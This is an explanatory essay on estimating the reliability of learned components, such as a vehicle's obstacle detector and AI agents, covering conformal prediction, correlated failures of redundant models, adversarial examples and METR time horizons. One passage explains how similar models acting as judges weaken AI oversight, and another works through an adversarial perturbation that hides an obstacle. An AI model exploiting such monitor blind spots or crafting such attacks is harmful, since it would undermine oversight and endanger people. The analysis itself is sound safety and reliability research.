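The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that the calibration examples and the new input are equally likely to arrive in any order. The new input's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores. In the example, it has at least a 990 in 1,000 chance of being among the 990 smallest, and in that case the set contains the true answer. The argument holds for any network, but a bad one produces large sets that rule out little.

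Engineers should also calibrate only on images that contain an obstacle. If just 0.5% of all images do, a detector that always outputs {clear} is right 99.5% of the time but misses every obstacle. With calibration on obstacles alone, and a vehicle that brakes whenever the set includes "obstacle", α is an upper limit on the camera's average miss probability, which is the number used in the fault tree. Lowering α causes more unnecessary braking.

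### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee is for average coverage over all inputs. Suppose 2% of obstacles are in fog, and the sets include "obstacle" for half of those and for every obstacle in clear weather. The overall coverage is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.5, or 99%, which meets the guarantee. If the vehicle moves to a region where 30% of obstacles are in fog, the inputs are no longer exchangeable with the calibration examples, and coverage falls to 85%.

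Guaranteeing a very low error rate takes a great deal of data. The rank in step 3 cannot be higher than n, so n must be at least 1/α − 1. For an error rate of one in a million, that is 999,999 obstacles. With fewer, the only set that satisfies the guarantee is the set of every possible answer, and a vehicle that acted on it would brake all the time.

The guarantee also averages over the calibration sets that engineers might have collected, so it may not hold for the one they have. With 999,999 obstacles, the threshold is the highest score among them, and there is a 37% chance that it allows more than one miss in a million. Engineers need about three million obstacles to be 95% sure that the highest score allows no more than that. The failure-free test rule gives the same number, because both results depend on the chance that none of n obstacles belongs to the worst millionth.

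A passenger would like a guarantee for the image in front of the car now. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain that an exact guarantee for each input is impossible without assumptions about the distribution of the data. As *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) summarises the result, any method that offers such a guarantee must produce trivial prediction sets when inputs vary continuously. Intuitively, exactly the same image never appears twice, so no amount of data can rule out an error on any particular image.

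Engineers can get a weaker guarantee by calibrating separately for fog and for clear weather, which gives the chosen coverage in each. But each condition needs enough examples of its own. Guaranteeing a miss rate of one in a million in fog, for instance, takes a million examples of obstacles in fog. The guarantee also doesn't cover conditions that nobody has identified.

*Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* takes another approach, limiting an average in which high error rates count for more. Suppose the engineer squares each group's error rate, averages the squares and requires the square root of that average to be at most 0.01. A group with 50% errors can then make up at most 0.04% of inputs, compared with 2% under the ordinary guarantee.

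### Uncertainty wrappers

An uncertainty wrapper leaves the component's answer unchanged and adds an upper limit on the component's error rate in the current conditions. Michael Kläs and colleagues at a Fraunhofer institute in Germany developed the idea. *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (Kläs, 2018) separates three sources of uncertainty: the model's errors under good conditions, extra errors caused by poor input such as a blurred image, and use outside the scope for which engineers trained and tested the model.

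The wrapper treats the component as a closed box. It uses a decision tree to sort the test cases by conditions, such as rain or darkness, into groups with different error rates. For each group it calculates an upper limit on the error rate at a stated level of confidence, which *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) calls a dependable estimate. In use, the wrapper finds the group that matches the current conditions and outputs that group's limit.

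The camera's test results show how this works. Suppose the test also included ten obstacles in smoke, none of which the camera missed.

| Condition | Misses | Obstacles | Observed rate | Upper limit, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 40 | 99,000 | 0.0004 | 0.00053 |
| Fog | 60 | 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.074 |
| Smoke | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.26 |

The limit for smoke is high because ten obstacles are weak evidence, whereas the detector's own confidence might be high in smoke. An engineer can also put each limit directly into a fault tree for that condition. The limits assume that obstacles are independent, so if a thousand foggy obstacles came from only ten mornings, the limit should be much higher than 0.074.

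The limits jump at the boundaries between groups. If the tree defines fog as visibility below 200 metres, the limit rises about 140-fold when visibility drops from 201 to 199 metres, although the camera's view barely changes. The 2022 study examined ways to make these transitions more gradual.

Use outside the tested scope is the hardest source of uncertainty to quantify. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the vehicle is in conditions the test did not cover, and the engineer cautiously assumes that the camera misses everything there. In clear weather the overall limit becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00053, or about 0.0105. Nearly all of this comes from the 1% figure, which is based on judgement rather than test data.

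Jöckel and Kläs compared wrappers with deep ensembles in 2021 and concluded that wrappers are especially useful when training data are limited. Because Kläs helped develop the wrappers, an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

### Can the two kinds of uncertainty be separated?

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) treats the distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty as important for learned models too. More training will help a detector that is unsure because it has never seen a horse-drawn cart, but not one that is unsure because the image is too dark to show anything.

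A common method uses an ensemble and measures uncertainty by entropy, which for two possible answers is 0 bits when one of them is certain and 1 bit when they are equally likely:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + disagreement

Researchers treat the average entropy of the networks' predictions as aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement between them as epistemic uncertainty. If two networks both give an obstacle a probability of 0.5, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all counted as aleatoric. If one gives 1 and the other gives 0, the average prediction is still 0.5 and the total is still 1 bit, but all of it counts as epistemic.

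In practice, the aleatoric and epistemic figures do not separate the two kinds of uncertainty. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes experiments in which the aleatoric figure detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as the epistemic one, although this should be an epistemic task. The epistemic figure predicted where human labellers disagree about as well as the aleatoric one. The paper concludes that an exact split is impossible. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) tested the entropy method and one other, and neither separated the two kinds.

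One reason is that the formula relies on the networks' outputs to distinguish noise from lack of knowledge. Every network in the ensemble might output 0.5 for a horse-drawn cart because none has learned to classify one, and the formula would label that uncertainty aleatoric. Training choices also affect how uncertainty is classified. The 2024 paper warns that strict regularization, which keeps a network's parameters small or simple, can make a model report aleatoric uncertainty where it should report epistemic.

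Other researchers are less pessimistic. *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2022) also found that the two estimates affect each other, but that ensembles separated them better than the other methods tested. Bickford Smith and colleagues object to the question itself, because researchers want to measure more than two things but have only two words for them. They propose defining uncertainty by the decision it has to inform.

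The braking system involves two such decisions. Engineers choosing which images to label next can start with those on which the ensemble's members disagree most, and an imperfect split only wastes some of their effort. The two-loop simulation is more demanding because its outer loop needs a distribution for the camera's long-run miss rate. Disagreement about one image does not provide that distribution, even if the split is perfect, so engineers still have to derive it from labelled obstacles and a judgement of how well those represent the obstacles on the road.

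## Do redundant learned components fail independently?

An engineer who knows the miss rates of the camera and the radar accurately still does not know how often both miss the same obstacle. Multiplying the two rates in the braking example gave 0.00001, but if the misses may be dependent, the Fréchet bounds allow a joint miss rate as high as 0.001.

Many of the smallest numbers in risk assessments come from multiplying the failure probabilities of components assumed to fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe three versions of a program whose outputs go to a voter, which takes the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the versions fail independently, the voted system fails on about 3 inputs in a trillion.

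### The beta-factor model

Redundant pumps can fail together because of a flood, a shared power supply or the same maintenance error. The usual correction is the beta-factor model, which adds one number, β, the probability that when one component fails, the others have failed from the same cause. If each component fails with probability p, the model treats βp as common-cause failure and the remaining (1 − β)p as independent. Two components then both fail with probability

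βp + (1 − β)²p²

For two pumps with p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the probability that both fail is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.0011, eleven times the result for independent failures. A third pump would reduce it only to about 0.001, because the first term stays the same.

Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, reports that Bourne, Edwards and colleagues had some hardware data in 1981 for β values between 0.07 and 0.4. Over that range, the pair of pumps would fail 8 to 40 times as often as independence predicts. Bourne and colleagues also considered a system that needs two of its three components to work and may fail at most once in 1,000 demands. Each component could fail 18 times in 1,000 demands if failures were independent, but only about 5 times with realistic common causes.

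Littlewood calls these data scanty and questions whether β is constant, though he found little hard evidence either way. If making components more reliable mainly removes faults that only one of them has, the shared faults remain and β rises.

When two computers run the same detector on the same image, β is 1 for misses, because the second copy misses every obstacle that the first one misses. The second copy still protects the vehicle if one of the computers breaks.

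### Twenty-seven versions of one program

A second component protects against design faults only if its design is different. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification and a voter compares the outputs. Its proponents expected the teams to make different mistakes, so that their programs would rarely fail on the same input.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 test cases. The experimenters then ran all 27 on a million randomly generated inputs and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

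The versions were reliable, with an average failure rate of 0.0007, and six never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, we would expect about 127 such inputs, and the difference is about 100 standard deviations. On two of the inputs, eight versions failed at once.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and the shared faults occurred at both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The specification was clear on both points. The programmer with the most experience of such systems shared several faults with other participants.

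Redundancy still helped a great deal. According to the experiment's counts, a single version failed on 700 inputs in a million, while an average pair of versions failed together on about 13. If the failures had been independent, the pair would have failed together on 0.36 inputs in a million, so an analyst who assumed independence would have underestimated the pair's failure probability by a factor of 36.

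Knight and Leveson concluded only that independence did not hold for this program. Supporters of N-version programming, led by Algirdas Avizienis at UCLA, objected that the students had worked without a prescribed method and had tested too little. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They cited their own study of six versions, in which only one pair of identical faults was among the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs.

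*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered that two different faults can cause failures on the same input, so counting identical faults does not test whether versions fail independently. It added that the UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed the algorithms, which left little room for the versions to differ. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics used 20 new versions from four universities and also rejected independence.

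Knight and Leveson have the better case on the statistical question. The strength of the dependence in industrial software is less clear, because all these experiments used small programs written by students. Cai, Lyu and Vouk's *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, published years later, still described the correlation of faults as a debatable topic.

The experiment could detect dependence only because joint failures were fairly common. Butler and Finelli imagine three versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would calculate about 3 joint failures in 10 billion hours, when the true figure is about 1,000.

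### Why separately written programs fail together

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), published a year before the experiment, presents a model that explains such results. Its central idea is that some inputs are harder than others.

Let θ(x) be the fraction of all the programs that teams might write for a task that would fail on input x. If two teams work separately, the chance that both of their programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs in use gives

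P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the result if the components fail independently. The second is the variance of difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that a version has a 10% chance of failing on each of these and never fails on the rest. The average failure probability is 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001, so if failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in a million. The actual probability is 0.01 × 0.1², or 0.0001, which is 100 times higher. If the first version fails, the input must be a hard one, so the second has a 10% chance of failing too.

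The table keeps the average at 0.001 and varies how concentrated the failures are.

| Share of inputs that are hard | Chance that a version fails on a hard input | Both fail | Relative to independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 10 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 |

In the last row, every version fails on the same inputs and redundancy achieves nothing.

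Hughes reached a similar result for hardware in 1987. When one pump fails to start, the conditions are probably stressful for pumps, so the next pump is more likely to fail too.

The camera's miss probability was 0.06 in fog and 0.0004 in clear weather, with 1% of obstacles in fog. Suppose a second, separately trained detector has the same rates, and the two miss obstacles independently within each kind of weather. Both then miss 0.01 × 0.06² + 0.99 × 0.0004² of obstacles, or about 0.000036, which is 36 times what it would be if their misses were independent overall. Any further variation in difficulty, such as between thin and dense fog, would raise the joint miss rate.

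The variance is hard to measure for hand-written software. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes the model as essentially conceptual for this reason. A real project has two or three versions, but the formula describes an average pair from a large population, so a particular pair may share no faults or fail together every time.

Learned components are easier to study in this way because engineers can train many copies of a network without writing each one by hand, as D'Amour and colleagues did with 50 image classifiers. Engineers could train 50 camera detectors and estimate θ for each test obstacle as the fraction that miss it. This would measure the dependence between detectors trained on the same data, but detectors from different developers might be more diverse.

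### Forcing versions to differ

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every team chooses its methods from the same range. Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, to teams that must use different methods, such as different programming languages. If θ_A and θ_B are the difficulties of an input for the two methods, then

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

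The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and the pair then fails together less often than it would if failures were independent. Suppose method A fails one time in ten on 1% of inputs, and method B does the same on a different 1%. Each fails on 0.1% of inputs overall, but they never fail together. The theorem shows that this is possible, but engineers still have to find two methods whose weaknesses differ in this way.

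*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that Airbus used diverse software, meaning separately developed versions of the same program, in the A320, A330 and A340, although certification did not depend on it. Boeing rejected it for the 777 because keeping teams apart would restrict communication between software and system engineers, and that communication helps them find errors in the requirements. Both companies used more than one type of processor. At the time of the review, there were no reports of a catastrophic failure caused by software design faults in systems with diverse software, but there was too little data to show how much the diversity had contributed to this record.

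A cheaper method is to give identical programs slightly different inputs. Littlewood and colleagues cite a study of Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software on loosely connected machines. The pairs survived 82% of failures caused by software, because the copies were seldom in exactly the same state. Ammann and Knight tested programs from the Knight and Leveson experiment and, after a failure, reran them on a slightly altered input. The chance of a second failure ranged from zero to 99%, depending on the fault. A vehicle's detector gets a slightly different input with each new camera image, which helps if a miss depends on fine details of one image, but much less if the obstacle is in dense fog.

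### Errors that learned models share

Results from *GroupEnsemble*, the study of object detectors in simulated fog, suggest that separately trained image models share many of their errors. An ensemble's average precision was only slightly higher than a single network's, and the advantage was even smaller in fog. If the networks had missed different objects, combining them should have recovered many of the misses, especially in fog, where they missed more. The evidence is indirect because average precision also counts false detections and depends on how the system combines the networks' outputs.

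Researchers have measured shared errors more directly in language models. A common measure is how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question that both get wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) calculated this for hundreds of models in two collections of test results. In the collection from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree 12.7% of the time, and every pair agreed more often than that. In the other collection, HELM, 97.5% of pairs agreed more often than they would by chance. Two related models from Meta agreed on 97% of the questions that both got wrong.

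*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that, on questions some of them got wrong, the failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If errors were independent, a majority vote of 15 models that were each right only 75% of the time would be right on about 98% of questions. Weaker models outvoting a good one therefore explains little of the shortfall unless the models share errors.

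On 1.6% of the questions, all 15 models were wrong. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on only about 6 questions in a million, even if every model except the best had been wrong half the time.

Faults in the tests may cause some of these shared errors. If the answer key is wrong, good models will tend to give the same answer and be marked wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong. All 37 chose the same wrong option on one of these questions, and 36 did on six others. Flawed questions could explain some of that agreement. But on many of the 160, the models were split between several wrong options, which is harder to explain by a single mistake in the key.

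The models may also be confident in the errors they share. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model both got a question wrong, both tended to be confident. All four models were wrong on six questions. The study is exploratory, and one of its comparisons, based on only 12 shared errors, was not statistically significant. If the pattern holds, joint errors will often occur without a low confidence score.

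The joint failure probability in a fault tree covers all cases where two models both fail, whether or not they give the same wrong answer. If their answers differ, a system that compares them can raise an alarm and hand over to a person. If they give the same wrong answer, the comparison doesn't detect the failure. In obstacle detection, two detectors that miss the same obstacle always agree, because both report that nothing is there.

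The same problem arises when one model supervises another. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses language models to judge other models' answers and argues that similarity between the models weakens this oversight. A judge that shares a model's misconception is likely to approve the resulting error.

### Shared training data as a common cause

Two detectors trained on the same images may both miss whatever those images lack, such as a lorry lying on its side. If the people who labelled the images overlooked distant cyclists, both detectors learn to ignore them. Developers also often start from the same pretrained network, and their detectors can then inherit its weaknesses even if each developer collects new images afterwards.

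Shared test data cause a separate problem, the state-of-knowledge correlation between the two estimated miss rates.

Models from different companies may not fail independently, just as programs written by students at two universities did not in Knight and Leveson's experiment. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models with shared characteristics made more similar errors, and that the errors of more accurate models were more correlated. Flawed answer keys may contribute to the second result, but it also fits Littlewood's fear that β might rise as components became more reliable.

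Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of obstacles. Half of these misses are random, and the other half come from a particular 0.1% of obstacles, each of which every detector independently has a 50% chance of missing. Two detectors then miss the same obstacle about 0.025% of the time. If better training removes all the random misses, the single miss rate halves to 0.05%, but the joint rate stays at about 0.025%, so β, the ratio of the joint rate to the single rate, doubles from 0.25 to 0.5. An engineer who assumed that β was constant would expect the joint rate to halve as well.

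Language models have also made it much cheaper to write many versions of an ordinary program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with this. If one model writes all the versions, its systematic errors become a common cause of failure. Varying the model, the programming language and the wording of the specification would make the versions differ to some extent, but the voted system would still need testing as a whole.

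### Do camera and radar restore diversity?

Adding a different kind of sensor provides more diversity than adding a second camera detector. Littlewood and colleagues use the term functional diversity for systems that perform one function in different ways, such as aircraft instruments that measure speed or altitude by different physical principles. A radar measures reflections of its own radio waves, so darkness and glare that blind a camera need not affect it.

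The covariance determines whether this makes the misses independent. In the table below, the camera has the same miss rates as before, and 1% of obstacles are in fog. The radar misses 1% of obstacles on average in every row, but the rows differ in how those misses are split between fog and other weather. The radar figures are invented, and the sensors miss obstacles independently within each kind of weather.

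| Radar's miss rate in fog | Radar's miss rate in clear weather | Joint misses per 100,000 obstacles | Braking system fails once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.0101 | 0.5 | 6.6 million hours |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 5 million hours |
| 0.3 | 0.0071 | 18 | 520,000 hours |

Testing both sensors on the same 100,000 obstacles would reveal the dependence in the last row. It would take more than a million obstacles to distinguish the first row from the second and show that the sensors fail together less often than independent sensors would, so a cautious engineer would not claim that benefit.

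The test can also hide dependence if people mark the obstacles by looking at the camera's images. They will tend to overlook obstacles that aren't visible in them, which are the ones where the radar matters most. Any of these that the radar also misses will then not be counted. An independent record of the obstacles, such as one made by staging them at known positions, avoids this.

Different sensors may still share a learned component. In many designs, one network combines the camera and radar signals before deciding whether an obstacle is present. If that network learns to ignore a radar reflection when the image looks clear, the system will miss an obstacle that the camera misses, even though the radar worked. The fault tree's AND gate would then be wrong, because the radar could no longer trigger the brakes alone.

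Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, develop an approach by Littlewood and Rushby that avoids measuring the dependence. It pairs a complex channel A, which will sometimes fail, with a channel B so simple that it may never fail. The engineer estimates the probability that B is imperfect, instead of its failure rate. The cautious assumption is that an imperfect B fails whenever A does, which gives

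P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

If a camera misses 0.001 of obstacles and an engineer is 90% confident that a simple backup is perfect, the probability that both fail on an obstacle is at most 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001. The two probabilities can be multiplied because whether the backup is perfect does not vary with the input.

Burns and Littlewood apply the probability of perfection to whether a program finishes its calculations on time, which engineers can analyse mathematically. Perfect obstacle detection is a much stronger claim. A short program that brakes when a rangefinder detects something ahead may contain no coding errors, but the rangefinder can still miss a dark or half-hidden obstacle. An engineer could justify a high probability of perfection only for a narrower task, such as stopping for a large reflective barrier at a known distance.

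## How do errors build up through a chain of learned steps?

A neural network is a chain of layers, and an error in the image passes through all of them before it affects the brakes. The vehicle's reaction then changes the next image, so a mistake can also carry over from one decision to the next. The chains are even longer for AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks.

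### One network and a noisy sensor

The linear formula for measurement uncertainty also works for a network, with matrices in place of single derivatives. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the input errors, and J holds the derivative of every output with respect to every input, then

output covariance ≈ J Σ Jᵀ

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. For a network with L layers, J is the product of the layers' own derivative matrices, J_L … J₂J₁. If each of ten layers can double an error, the network can magnify it by up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, though the worst cases of different layers rarely line up so well.

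Suppose the camera's image has 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. The detector turns them into a score and reports an obstacle if the score is above zero. The derivative of the score with respect to each pixel's brightness is either +0.02 or −0.02, and each pixel has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The error in one pixel alone would give the score a standard deviation of 0.0002. The variances of independent errors add up, so all 10,000 pixels together give the score a standard deviation of 0.0002 × √10,000, or 0.02. Errors this small will not make the detector miss an obstacle with a score of 1.5.

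To use sampling instead, engineers add different random noise to many copies of an image, run the detector on each copy and measure the spread of the scores. The single network in the *GroupEnsemble* study takes 11 milliseconds per image, so 1,000 copies would take 11 seconds, which is fast enough for a test bench but too slow for a moving vehicle.

### Adversarial examples

Now suppose someone changes every pixel by 0.01 but chooses the direction, brightening the pixels with negative derivatives and darkening the others. The effects no longer cancel, so the score falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02, or 2, from 1.5 to −0.5, and the detector misses the obstacle. Random errors of the same size moved the score by about 0.02. The ratio between the two effects is the square root of the number of pixels, so it grows with image size.

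An input altered like this is called an adversarial example. Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in 2013, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy explained it this way in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). In their best-known case, a network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after a change too small to see.

The linear formula gives the right answer here only if Σ describes errors that are aligned with the derivatives, and no engineer would choose such a Σ for sensor noise. Sampling would not find the problem either, because a fall of 1.5 is 75 standard deviations of the random effect. Both methods correctly show that ordinary noise is harmless, but the wider assumption that small input errors have small effects is false.

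### Guaranteed bounds

Interval arithmetic covers every possible change up to a given size, whether random or deliberate. If a layer calculates y = Wx + b, and each input lies within r of a central value c, then

centre of y = Wc + b

radius of y = |W| r

where |W| is the matrix W without its minus signs. Many networks then replace negative values by zero, which the computer does to both ends of each interval. If the final score stays above zero over its whole interval, no change within r can hide the obstacle. In the example the interval is 1.5 ± 2, so the guarantee fails, and the attack above confirms that it should.

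In deeper networks the intervals are often much too wide because the same input reaches a unit by several routes, just as an interval can become too wide when an uncertain number appears twice in a formula. A computer can find exact bounds by checking both cases for every unit whose output could be either zero or positive, but 50 such units allow about 10¹⁵ combinations. Practical tools discard most of these early, and engineers also train networks to keep the intervals narrow.

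That training lowers accuracy. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) trained such networks on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They could guarantee a correct answer for about 64% of test images when each colour value may change by 2 levels out of 255, and for about 35% when it may change by 8. On unaltered images, the networks were right about 80% and 54% of the time respectively, whereas ordinary networks exceed 95%.

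Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed in 2019, works for larger images. The classifier labels many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of the copies (more than half) get that answer, no change to the image smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the answer. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations of the bell curve, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the image's values. Carlini and colleagues (2022) certified 71% of ImageNet photographs against changes of size 0.5. A change of that size, spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 values in a typical ImageNet input, is a third of one brightness level in each, which is much smaller than the change a raindrop on the lens would make.

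These results are too weak to use in the braking system's fault tree. If engineers could guarantee detection for 71% of obstacles, the upper bound on the camera's miss probability under attack would be 0.29, compared with 0.001 in the ordinary test.

### When an action changes the next input

Suppose the vehicle also has a learned steering component, trained to copy human drivers. Its training recordings mostly show a car in the middle of its lane. A small mistake moves the car towards the edge, where the component has seen few examples, so its next decision is more likely to be wrong too. This is distribution shift caused by the component's own actions.

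Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 how much this can cost. In the version that *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives, the component has a probability ε of choosing a different action from the expert at each step, and a task has H steps, each of which can cost at most 1. The total extra cost is then at most about

min(H, εH²)

The expected loss grows with the square of the number of steps, H, if the car cannot get back on track after a mistake. When the chance of a mistake at each step is ε, the chance that the first one happens at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t − 1). The car then loses the remaining H − t + 1 steps. Multiplying this loss by its probability and adding over all t gives about εH²/2 when εH is small.

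The table shows the expected number of bad steps for ε = 0.001.

| Steps | Recovers at once | Each mistake costs 5 steps | Never recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 5 | 368 |

At ten decisions a second, 1,000 steps take 100 seconds. A test on recorded human driving would give an error rate of one in 1,000 decisions for all three columns, because a recording does not show where the component's mistake would have taken the car.

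Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). The component runs, and an expert gives the right action for each situation it reaches. Engineers add these answers to the training data, retrain the component and repeat. The number of mistakes then grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. The paper demonstrates the method on steering in a racing game and on Super Mario Bros.

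The improvement depends on mistakes being recoverable. According to *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023), DAgger replaces H² with μH if no single mistake adds more than μ to the total loss when the expert takes over afterwards. In the worst case, where some mistakes are unrecoverable, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* concludes that methods like DAgger cannot do better than plain copying. In emergency braking, a detector that misses an obstacle in one image at 100 metres can still find it in the next, but at 10 metres on a motorway there may be no time left to stop.

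### A half-life for AI agents

An agent that repairs a program or trains a classifier also depends on its own earlier actions. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures how success falls as such tasks get longer, where a task's length is the time a skilled person needs for it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted success rate is 50%. The horizon therefore measures task difficulty, not how long the agent can work by itself.

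Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents fail like components with a constant failure rate. For every minute a person would need, the agent has the same chance of failing, however far it has come. If T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 0.5^(t / T₅₀)

T₅₀ is then a half-life, so an agent that completes half of all one-day tasks completes a quarter of two-day tasks. This exponential decline would occur if each task consisted of many small steps, every step had the same independent chance of failure, and one failure ruined the whole task. In a fault tree, the step failures would be basic events under one OR gate.

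The formula also gives the horizon for any other success rate p:

T_p = T₅₀ × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth of it. Ord's best data point, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was close to the prediction. Its 50% horizon was 59 minutes and its 80% horizon was 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, and noise in the estimates could explain the difference.

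Later figures fit the constant-rate model less well. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. The constant-rate model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but the estimate was 27 minutes, or 0.09 of the 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6, on a larger set of tasks, METR estimated 11 hours 59 minutes at 50% and a little over an hour at 80%, a similar ratio.

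### Two horizons from one curve

METR does not measure the two horizons separately. As METR (2026) explains in a note on its modelling assumptions, it fits one curve per agent,

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

and reads both horizons from it. The 50% horizon is h and the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so the ratio between them depends only on the slope β. For Opus 4.5, the two published figures imply a β of about 0.58.

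Very easy tasks strongly influence that slope. The fitted curve predicts almost no failures on short tasks, so a few unexpected ones flatten the whole curve. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered data had fewer failures. Part of the gap between the two horizons therefore comes from failures on easy tasks and their effect on the fitted curve.

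The task lengths are uncertain too. Of the 228 tasks in METR's larger set, 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of those. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through to the horizons. If the errors for different tasks are unrelated, they largely average out, so the confidence intervals widen by only 14%. But a shared error as large as the typical difference between two people's speeds would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The state-of-knowledge correlation has the same cause, since errors that many estimates share do not cancel. The rate at which horizons grow from one generation of models to the next was more robust, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

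Safety usually requires success rates far above 80%, where the estimated horizon depends heavily on the choice of curve. For Opus 4.5, the constant-rate model with the same T₅₀ gives a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes, while METR's curve, extended to 99%, gives about 7 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, estimating them would require many more very short tasks, and the results would depend heavily on a few broken tasks.

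METR also warned on its page that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Time horizons measured on tasks that a computer can score may therefore be weak evidence of how well models do work that requires judgement.

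### Does the failure rate fall during a task?

Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a new analysis that had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve,

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

where s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1, falls during the task if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The estimates for agents were all below 1 and clustered around 0.6, while the estimate for people was 0.37. Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task.

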